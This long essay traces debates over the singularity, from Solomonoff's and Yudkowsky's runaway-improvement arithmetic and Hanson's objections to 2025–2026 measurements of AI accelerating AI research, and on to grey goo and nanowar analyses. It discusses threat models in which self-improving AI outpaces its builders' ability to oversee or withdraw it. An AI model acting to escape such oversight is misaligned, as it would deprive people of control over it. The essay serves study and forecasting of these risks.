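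Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the 1998 discussion, thought that companies and markets had already produced superhuman intelligence, since no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747. He described Western society as a "Great Market" that formed itself into a war machine in the 1940s and later into an organisation that could put people on the Moon, then dissolved each when its job was done. But governments set the goals and paid for the work in both cases, so these examples are poor evidence that society can manage a dangerous transition with nobody in charge.

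Kurzweil expected the boundary between people and machines to disappear. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that people would become vastly smarter by connecting themselves to machines, and that the resulting intelligence would still represent human civilisation, which already depends on machines. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) adds tiny robots working inside the body and brain. He thought people who chose not to be enhanced would also be safe, because superhuman intelligences would use only a trivial part of their power to serve them, but he gave little reason to expect that they would keep serving them.

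Kurzweil's transition is gradual only in that it has no sudden jump. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. At that pace, about half would come in the last decade, or roughly a thousand years' worth each year. In the same essay he wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control". A legislature trying to regulate technology in the 2090s would find change that fast hard to distinguish from a hard takeoff.

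### Social shear

In the September 1998 list discussion, Hal Finney suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. He described a possible "social shear", in which some people push ahead as fast as they can, others hang back, and others try to hold society together. Finney warned that such strain often ends catastrophically.

Hanson replied that there have always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the speed at which people can absorb change has long limited economic growth. This is a good reason to doubt that a backlog of inventions is dangerous in itself. But even familiar growth can badly hurt particular groups. Power looms spread through Britain over decades, slowly enough for the economy to adjust, but handloom weavers still lost most of their income.

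Sandberg explained in his February message how the strain could turn violent. Technology tends to make terror weapons easier to build, so groups that fall behind may still be able to hurt the leaders. The leaders might then race ahead until they feel invulnerable, or try to control everyone else, which Sandberg thought would be costly and risky. He hoped for many groups at every level of development, so that weaker ones could ally against any single leader. Vinge imagined something like a third world scattered through rich countries, perhaps city block by city block, and expected "acute social strains".

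More and Kurzweil disagreed in 2002 about whether people slow to adopt new technology would hold back everyone else. More had advised businesses on new software and had often seen it fail because managers did not change how people worked. He expected the slower parts of society to slow down the faster ones. Kurzweil compared resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around, and pointed out that farmers who still plough with oxen have not slowed Intel's work on microprocessors. The slowest groups limit how far ahead anyone can get, and therefore limit the shear, if More is right but not if Kurzweil is.

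Kurzweil also argued that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the long-term growth of technology. This is evidence that progress is hard to stop, but tens of millions of people died while his curve kept rising smoothly. More showed greater concern for individuals, noting that even a temporary, local halt in medical progress could kill people.

### Adoption and technological leads since 2025

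Early evidence on AI adoption mostly supports More's second objection. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. Gallup found in 2025 that 40% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 8% used it daily. Use has grown considerably since then, but most American businesses still do not use AI.

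In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official employment records. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but the economists found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the eleven occupations they studied. This looks like the early decades of the business computer, although the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the models were much weaker.

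Sandberg's expectation that rivals would stay close has also held up so far. OpenAI released its first reasoning model without publishing the method, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later, in January 2025. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular leaderboard fell from 9.3% to 1.7% in about a year. The leaderboard relies on users voting for the better of two anonymous answers, so it may miss differences on harder work, and it leaves out unreleased models. In late 2026, the best models that anyone can download are still only some months behind the leading commercial ones.

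A lead of a few months could become much more valuable if AI speeds up research. At ten times today's pace, six months would bring as much progress as five years do now. The adoption figures are no guide to how soon that might happen, because an AI company can use its own models to build better ones without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. The leading companies already use AI to write much of their code.

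More had anticipated part of this in 2002. He expected psychology and culture to slow progress until people could understand and modify their own minds. He thought Kurzweil's formulas might then underestimate progress in the final stages, as practice caught up with technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that such an acceleration would force governments to settle questions such as the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space much faster than their institutions normally work, with no time for slow trial and error. More's gradual transition relies on that kind of trial and error to correct its mistakes.

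## Whether self-improvement would run away or slow down

If a self-improving machine doubles its abilities every few years, its builders can watch what each version does and withdraw a bad one. They soon won't have time to do this if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Control therefore depends partly on whether the machine finds improvements faster or slower as it becomes more capable.

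In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated the stakes with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Because a small share of neutrons emerge late, the reaction doubled only every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes, or about fourteen doublings. If the neutrons that emerge immediately had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken less than a second and a half. Yudkowsky did not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. Fermi understood his material well enough to calculate beforehand when the reaction would sustain itself, but nobody could make a comparable calculation for AI.

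### The speed argument

Good described the intelligence explosion without saying how long it would take. Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, gave it a timetable. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years, and that twice as many of them would halve it twice as fast. Machines as capable as people could join them. As the cost fell, the same money would buy more artificial scientists, who would bring the cost down even faster.

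Let *c* be the size of the whole community, with the human one counting as 1, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys compared with the start. *R* is yearly spending, measured in human-sized communities at the starting price. Solomonoff's equations are

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*,

where *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that costs halve every four years while *c* stays at 1. Together they give

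d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

The *c*² matters because a quantity that grows in proportion to its square becomes infinite at a finite date, whereas one that grows in proportion to its size never does. If the first year's money buys a tenth of a community, growth becomes infinite after about 11 years. With ten times the spending, this takes about 4.5 years, and with a tenth of the spending, about 21.5. A hundredfold difference in budget therefore changes the wait by a factor of less than five.

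Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he still thought the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and computers all arriving in one year. He thought people had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it.

In November 1996 Yudkowsky gave the Extropians list a version that needs no calculus and no budget. Computer power doubles every two years. If the researchers are themselves computers, it doubles every two years of their own subjective time. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes one calendar year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes

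2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Later that month, Yudkowsky (1996) used a doubling time of eighteen months instead of two years and dated the Singularity to about 2025. He did this in *Nanotechnology*, an e-mail to a stranger whose interview he had read in *Fortune*. Computers had to become 100,000 times faster to match his estimate for the brain. That takes nearly seventeen doublings, or 25 years, and the series adds another three years. He also called the arguments "totally implausible" in the e-mail. He said they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world after four days of doubling, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think.

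### When each doubling is harder than the last

Yudkowsky's series assumes that the tenth doubling takes no more thought than the first. To drop this assumption, let *h* be the factor by which each doubling becomes harder than the one before. Step *n*, counting from zero, then takes

2 × (*h*/2)ⁿ years,

because the work grows by a factor of *h* each time while the researchers' speed grows by a factor of 2. If *h* is less than 2, the steps add up to 4/(2 − *h*) years.

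| *h* | First four doublings, in years | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.25 | 2, 1.25, 0.78, 0.49 | about 5.3 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | no end; a steady doubling every two years |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 | no end; each doubling takes longer |

Below 2, harder problems only postpone the runaway. At exactly 2, the extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel out, and progress looks like the ordinary improvement of computer chips. Above 2, the machines keep improving but more and more slowly.

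This illustration leaves out a great deal, most obviously physical limits. With *h* at 1, the twenty-first doubling would take about a minute, and nobody can design, make and test a chip in that time. But limits that stop the process late are little comfort, since ten doublings already make a machine a thousand times faster.

Experiments matter more, because even very fast researchers have to wait for the results, which slows progress from the beginning. Suppose thinking and experiments are equally important and only the thinking speeds up, so that doubling the researchers' speed multiplies the rate of progress by √2 instead of 2. Step *n* then takes 2 × (*h*/√2)ⁿ years, and progress runs away only if *h* is below about 1.41, instead of below 2. With an *h* of 1.25, it still runs away, but the total time rises from 5.3 years to about 17.

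### Hanson's case against a runaway

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's 1996 message in two lines, saying that computer power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that it would double every two subjective years. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson imagined an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard as the engineer improves, its intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. But people, he argued, tend to make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate.

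These examples suggest that *h* is greater than 1, but it has to be at least 2 to prevent a runaway in the simple series. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper against the singularity hypothesis cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each improvement took about eighteen times as much effort by the end. Over some twenty-one doublings, that gives an *h* of about 1.14. The institute presents the fall as a reason to expect AI progress to slow. The fall does show that easy discoveries run out, but in the simple series an *h* of 1.14 delays infinity only from four years to a little under five. If experiments count for half and don't speed up, the total is about ten years.

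Hanson's second argument fits the evidence on chips better. Computers had been making engineers much "smarter" for decades, but the doubling time of computer power had not shortened. He made the same point to the list on a larger scale. Progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and processors had become vastly faster over the past century without speeding up progress much. He also doubted that doubling the number of computer researchers next year would halve the doubling time of computer power.

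All this is evidence that thinking speed is often not what holds progress back. It is weaker evidence about machines that do the whole job, because people still did part of the work at human speed in each of Hanson's examples. Even if a tool made half of an engineer's work instantaneous, the engineer would finish only twice as fast. Most of the acceleration would come when machines took over the last of the work that people still did.

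Hanson's third argument was about economic growth. Smarter or faster minds make some kinds of work cheaper, which raises output once. Suppose the world economy grows by 3% a year and new machines suddenly make it 30% larger. It stays 30% larger than it would have been, but goes back to growing by 3% a year. Hanson allowed that a larger economy might also grow faster, but this would have been true for millennia, so it gave no reason to expect more than the historical acceleration. His argument challenges the inference from a single clever machine to an explosion. A feedback loop is different because each gain helps produce the next, and whether the gains shrink or grow depends on how quickly the work gets harder.

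### Replies on the Extropians list

Finney suggested that computers might have little effect on economic growth until they passed a threshold. In 1998 they did so little of the world's thinking that even a large increase in their speed might not show up in growth. He expected computers to overtake human brains in total power within a few decades. If programs could by then solve problems as skilfully as people, the world's capacity to solve problems might grow by a factor of thousands, and eventually billions. Hanson accepted these assumptions for the sake of argument and calculated that the economy would double about every two years, which he was not sure was fast enough for Vinge. That would still be growth of about 41% a year, more than ten times the usual rate for the world economy.

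Another member, John Clark, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovering them rose astronomically. Hanson replied that he would need to hear a reason to expect such a rise. Solomonoff had offered one possible reason in 1985. Two scientists working separately produce about twice as much as one, but they produce far more if they communicate well. People communicate through speech, which is very slow. The parts of one large machine could share everything they know, so Solomonoff expected a machine *n* times as large to do much more than *n* times as much science.

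Sullivan objected to Yudkowsky's series for a different reason. It treated the people who improved chips as constant, unaided minds, but they had used each generation of chips to design the next. Sullivan argued that this loop of self-improvement was already running and had produced steady exponential growth, and he saw no reason why the next step should be explosive. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that he had meant the series as an introduction to positive feedback, not a technical argument, and that it ignored improvements in the quality of thought, which More had doubted would come quickly.

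### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for a very fast takeoff. Hanson imagined UberTool, a company whose tools are useful for improving one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself until it is productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

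In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed something close to self-improvement, using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had foreseen the future of computing more clearly than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

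Yudkowsky thought that too little of Engelbart's output had fed back into the team's ability to produce more, because the people using the better tools still had the same brains. Yudkowsky (2008) made a similar point about chips in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, guessing that far faster computers would shorten Intel's doubling time only from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen, since computing speed was not what limited its engineers. He and Hanson read the history of chips in a similar way but disagreed about whether it was any guide to an AI that could rewrite its own mind.

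Yudkowsky and Hanson were also closer on speed than their debate suggests. In 2013 Yudkowsky described a middle case between a fizzle and an explosion, which he attributed roughly to Hanson. AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work, and the economy eventually doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, far faster than it ever has. But everyone's machines speed up together, which gives people some chance to react, whereas in Yudkowsky's explosion a single AI leaves the rest of the world behind.

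### Evidence from AI research in 2025 and 2026

Neither man had data on machines doing AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has begun to collect some. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks.

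The doublings have come faster over time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. A runaway would shorten the doubling time, but so would a rapid increase in spending on chips and researchers, and AI companies have increased spending on both.

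Part of the trend could also come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that thirty-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones, while difficulty rose steadily with length beyond that. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this easier range mainly in 2023 and 2024, so it can't explain why the doubling time has shortened since. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

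METR found much weaker results on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. If people still have to decide what is worth studying, Hanson's comparison to engineers with better tools remains fair.

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR attributed most of the current speed-up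 to AI. Outsiders cannot check these findings properly because Anthropic, to keep information from other developers, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Doubling the pace takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much more:

1. Better methods are only one source of progress, and larger training runs are another. To double the overall pace, researchers would have to find better methods two to three times as fast.
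2. Finding them takes experiments as well as thought. If the two matter equally and the experiments don't speed up, researchers must work four to nine times as fast, the square of the previous figure.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure is perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that they work about twelve times faster, though people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them. If Cotra is right, working ten times faster has produced twice the progress, whereas in Yudkowsky's series it would have produced ten times the progress. Experiments and scarce ideas hold AI research back a good deal, as Hanson expected, but it still moves faster than it used to.

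### Disagreement among forecasters

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew the most dramatic conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than the best human research team in the world. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The evidence was therefore very surprising, which is also a reason not to rely much on the model's next forecast.

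Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was unsurprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and wanted much more work before drawing conclusions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took a position between these views, separating the question of when AI research would be fully automated from whether an explosion would follow. He became much more confident that automation was near, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. The doubled pace ruled out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would cancel the benefit of extra researchers. But the shortage might still limit progress later, and some improvements might appear only in ever larger models, which need more chips.

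### The measurement that would settle it

For Davidson, the key question is whether AI research accelerates even if computing power stays fixed. Researchers could test this by giving an automated laboratory a constant stock of chips and timing each successive halving of the computing its software needs to reach a given level of ability. Improvement is running away if the intervals shrink and slowing down if they lengthen. METR's finding that the pace has doubled can't distinguish the two, because a single jump to a faster but steady pace is also consistent with Hanson's argument about one-time gains.

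No company has published such a series of timings. Because companies keep buying more chips, researchers would also have to estimate what the timings would have been without the added chips. They would need at least three intervals to see a trend, and in a runaway there might not be time to collect them. In the illustration, the first three doublings take about four of the 5.3 years when *h* is 1.25, and three and a half of the four years when *h* is 1.

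## Whether nanotechnology would come first and cause the disaster

Several early writers doubted that people would survive long enough to build a superintelligence. They expected molecular nanotechnology to arrive first, and feared either an accident with self-copying machines or a war fought with weapons made by nanotechnology. Later technical work weakened the case for the accident much more than the case for the war.

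### Drexler's arithmetic

In 1986 Drexler estimated how quickly an assembler could copy itself, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints. Each arm would contain about a million atoms, and a simple computer would add roughly 100 million. He put the whole machine at less than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. Working at a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

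One machine becomes two, then four, then eight. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough time for 36 doublings, so the number of machines is then

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion.

A machine of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, so the population would weigh a tonne after about 65 doublings, or 18 hours. Drexler calculated that with continued doubling the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but he pointed out that they would run out of chemicals long before that.

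His machines float in a bottle of suitable chemicals, and the calculation holds only if every copy works and has as much energy and raw material as the first. If half of the copies failed, the population would grow by a factor of 1.5 in each cycle instead of 2, and ten hours would produce about 2.2 million working machines. The population would still reach 69 billion about seven hours later, unless a shortage of energy or materials stopped the growth.

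Grey goo is a scenario in which replicators spread outside the bottle. Drexler imagined tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, perhaps after a laboratory accident. "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers," he wrote. Such a machine would have to find its own food, break down wood and soil into usable parts, and survive sunlight and weather. The bottled replicator doesn't need the equipment to do these things, so its copying time is a poor guide to how fast grey goo would spread.

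### Complexity, heat and warning time

In 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that if nuclear war did not kill people in 2000, grey goo would a few years later. Billy Brown replied that he had never found grey goo plausible. He argued that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, so designers would progress in small steps and no group would get far ahead of the others.

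Drexler's figures partly support this comparison. He allowed about a hundred atoms for each moving part, which implies up to 1.5 million parts in a complete replicator of 150 million atoms. A space shuttle had about 2.5 million. But many of the replicator's parts would probably be identical, which would make it easier to design.

Brown's objection applies more to war than to accidents. A surprise attack is much less tempting if rivals have nearly the same weapons, but the first laboratory to build a working replicator could still lose control of it, even after years of slow progress. Brown also limited his claim to the period before anyone overcame the design bottleneck, and a very capable AI might overcome it.

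Soon after Joy's essay appeared, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas made the first quantitative study of the danger, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). He used "ecophagy" to mean the consumption of the environment. He calculated that a machine of 70 million atoms might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else limited replication, its descendants could convert all living matter on Earth in a little over two hours.

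Distance is one limit on how fast replicators could spread. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single release site, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites. An accident would probably begin in one place, while an attacker could scatter replicators from aircraft.

Waste heat is a more general limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, which the Earth would have to radiate into space. In his simplified model, which leaves out the greenhouse effect, the shortest possible time for the last doubling is roughly

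*t* = (5 × 10²³) / (2.8 × 10⁷ *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷) seconds,

where *T* is the average surface temperature in kelvins. The top of the fraction is the heat from the last doubling, in joules. The bottom is the heat the Earth radiates each second minus what it receives from the Sun.

| Average surface temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C, about 4°C warmer than at the start | about 20 months |
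| 27°C | about 4 months |
| 100°C | about 16 days |

Grey goo would still be possible despite the heat, since replicators that brought the whole planet to boiling point could finish within weeks. But the heat makes fast replicators easy to detect and gives people more time to respond to slow ones. That time depends heavily on the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, which would cut the 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and noted that living things, after aeons of evolution, still spend about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon.

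Freitas found much less warning time for "gray dust", airborne replicators that would live on sunlight and the carbon in the air. If spreading took no time, they could block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days. If instruments first noticed them at 1%, people would have about three and a half hours to respond. Freitas suggested that better dust monitors might detect a population a hundred million times smaller than the one that darkens the sky, but because growth is exponential, this would extend the warning to only about 14 hours. His proposed defence, a fleet of tiny robots carrying nets, would take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. He concluded that every scenario seemed to allow early detection, but this is much less reassuring for gray dust than for grey goo.

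Freitas thought that replicators able to consume the biosphere were very unlikely to arise by accident, and would require a long, deliberate effort or experiments intended to create artificial life. An attacker, however, could let replicators multiply in secret, then have them stop copying and start destroying. He estimated that five trillion robots, weighing about 40 grams in total, could kill a person in one second. Defenders have several advantages while the attacker's robots are still multiplying, partly because it is easier to disable a machine than to build one. Once the attack begins, their only remaining advantage is any defense they have already prepared.

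These calculations assume that the defenders' nanotechnology is as good as the attacker's, so they offer little reassurance about a surprise attack by whoever develops it first. Freitas recommended a moratorium on building self-copying machines that forage for themselves, along with infrared surveillance from satellites and long-term research on defences. His moratorium was much narrower than Joy's relinquishment because it would allow most nanotechnology research to continue. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, raised several concerns about the paper but thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had mostly dealt in generalities.

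### Factories that cannot live in the wild

Drexler later decided that nobody needed to build the free-living replicators that had caused the alarm. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that a nanofactory, a fixed system of molecular machines, could be highly productive without containing any. The factory could not move about, feed on natural materials or evolve. One factory could make the parts for another, just as machine tools make parts for other machine tools. Phoenix and Drexler wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous replicator, which they thought would be very difficult to build and of little use.

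In this argument, grey goo changes from a likely accident into something a person would have to build on purpose. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" from more serious concerns. He complained that a newspaper report had him saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that powerful non-replicating weapons were a far greater danger.

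Factories of the safer design could still multiply fast enough to make nanowar a danger. If, for example, each factory could build another in a day and had enough materials and energy, one would become about a billion in thirty days. A government could outproduce every rival within weeks, and each rival would know that it had only weeks to act. Governments have obvious reasons to want weapons and almost none to want grey goo, which would destroy their own countries too. Phoenix and Drexler also thought military competition and arms control deserved more attention.

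### How each technology might lead to the other

In 1998 Bostrom thought it was an open question whether superintelligence or nanotechnology would come first, and that either would lead to the other fairly soon. A superintelligence could quickly work out how to build assemblers. Assemblers could build extremely fast computers, and he expected AI researchers using them to create superintelligence within perhaps a few years.

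If they failed, uploading offered another route. In a message to the Extropians list in September 1998, Bostrom cited Drexler's sketch of a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a human brain. An uploaded person running a million times faster than normal would experience about 2,700 years in a day. Bostrom thought the best human minds could use that time to design better computers and run experiments in a laboratory that worked at molecular speed. He concluded that the Singularity would come no later than uploading.

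Uploading avoids the problem of writing an intelligent program, but it requires a scan of a living or preserved brain detailed enough to copy the mind, which assemblers alone do not provide. The uploads would also need someone to give them a laboratory.

If nanotechnology comes first, governments may have its weapons for years before any superhuman mind can help to control them. Nanotechnology may soon follow if superintelligence comes first, but a superhuman mind would be present throughout. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), therefore repeated his 2002 argument for getting superintelligence first, so that it could help with the other dangers. He wanted people to build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

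Those two instructions conflict whenever care takes time. Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology quickly, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. Such weapons would still be developed under his preferred order, but the superintelligence or its owners would control them, so whether this is safer depends on what they want.

### Forecasts and results

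Most early forecasts put nanotechnology first. In 2005, nanotechnology specialists writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, felt safe predicting general-purpose molecular manufacturing within ten years. They left open whether AI would come before it, but quoted Lenat, who expected a singularity in less than ten years. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

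| Forecast | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier | Missed |
| Drexler: nanotechnology | 2015 | Missed |
| IEET: molecular manufacturing | 2015 | Missed |
| Lenat: a singularity | 2015 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky: AI at the current rate of progress | 2020 | Missed |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |
| Bostrom: superhuman AI | About 2033 | Still open |
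| Bostrom: nanotechnology | 2050 | Still open |

Early forecasters were too optimistic about both AI and nanotechnology, but their errors about nanotechnology look much larger. AI models now complete many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, while nobody has built even a crude assembler.

### The state of atomic construction

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, reserves the term "atomically precise manufacturing" for programmable methods that can make objects on an everyday scale. This excludes much of what people now call nanotechnology, such as DNA origami, in which researchers fold strands of DNA into tiny designed shapes. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports uses in sensing and drug delivery, but also continuing problems with stability and large-scale production. Even *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura,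 2026), which is sympathetic to Drexler's ideas, calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

The work closest to Drexler's proposal comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who together wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally images the atoms on a flat surface by moving a very sharp tip over it and measuring a tiny current. Researchers rarely know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so they can't rely on it to carry out a chemical reaction. The company instead uses a probe that ends in a flat piece of silicon, and tall, identical molecules standing on the surface below serve as the tips. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) reports that these molecules pulled single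 hydrogen atoms off the silicon in 27 of 28 trials, with no voltage to drive the reaction.

The next step was to add atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used molecules that each carry a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap:

1. The researchers remove two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to create a reactive site.
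2. They strip the iodine from one molecule and line up its carbon pair with the site.
3. They turn off the voltage and bring the two surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking an image after each attempt.
4. The carbon bonds to the silicon. When the researchers pull the surfaces apart, the weaker bond between the carbon and the rest of the molecule breaks, and the pair stays behind.

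They placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X and added new pairs on top of old ones to make chains of four atoms. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) describes related experiments that add carbon to bare silicon and remove silicon atoms from it.

The chemist Richard Smalley argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to place individual atoms and too sticky to let go of them. The Ottawa experiments show otherwise for a few reactions, since the carbon comes off where the researchers want it. But the researchers work at 4 kelvins (about −269°C) with a microscope that cannot build any part of itself, and they need a new molecule for each pair of carbon atoms they place.

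Accuracy is also far from what a replicator would need. Cowie and colleagues measured success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% for the four steps in building a pair of four-atom chains, which together give about a 70% chance of completing both chains without a mistake. To have even a 37% chance of placing a billion atoms perfectly, a machine would need an error rate of about one per billion placements. Real designs could tolerate or repair some errors, but they would still need far greater accuracy than Cowie and colleagues measured.

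Slow progress on assemblers does not prove that they are impossible or even very hard to build, because relatively few people have worked on them. AI companies, by contrast, spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Yudkowsky was right that AI would be easier to invest in. AI is also beginning to help with nanotechnology. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Of Bostrom's two routes, the one from AI to nanotechnology now looks more likely.

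### The case for racing without nanotechnology

Yudkowsky wanted to build AI quickly because he thought nanotechnology would probably destroy the world first. If a carefully built superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster, a 50% chance of a nanotechnology disaster before it is finished would justify a hurried AI with a risk of up to 55%. If the chance of a nanotechnology disaster is 1%, the limit falls to 10.9%. Developers should then take the extra time if they believe hurrying would add even one percentage point to the risk from AI. Speed may still have other benefits, such as earlier cures for disease, but nanotechnology is no longer much of a reason to hurry.

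If AI is what makes nanotechnology possible, a race to build AI also brings nanotechnology closer. An AI might become good enough to help design weapons before anyone has an AI that can reliably defend against them. The dangerous period that Yudkowsky hoped to skip would then occur during the development of AI itself. Moving quickly also can't protect anyone from an arms race over AI, because the speed is part of what makes rivals afraid.

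Engineered biology has increasingly replaced grey goo as the self-copying threat that people fear. Viruses and bacteria already copy themselves and survive in the wild, so nobody has to solve the problems that have held back assemblers. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. Earlier that year, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

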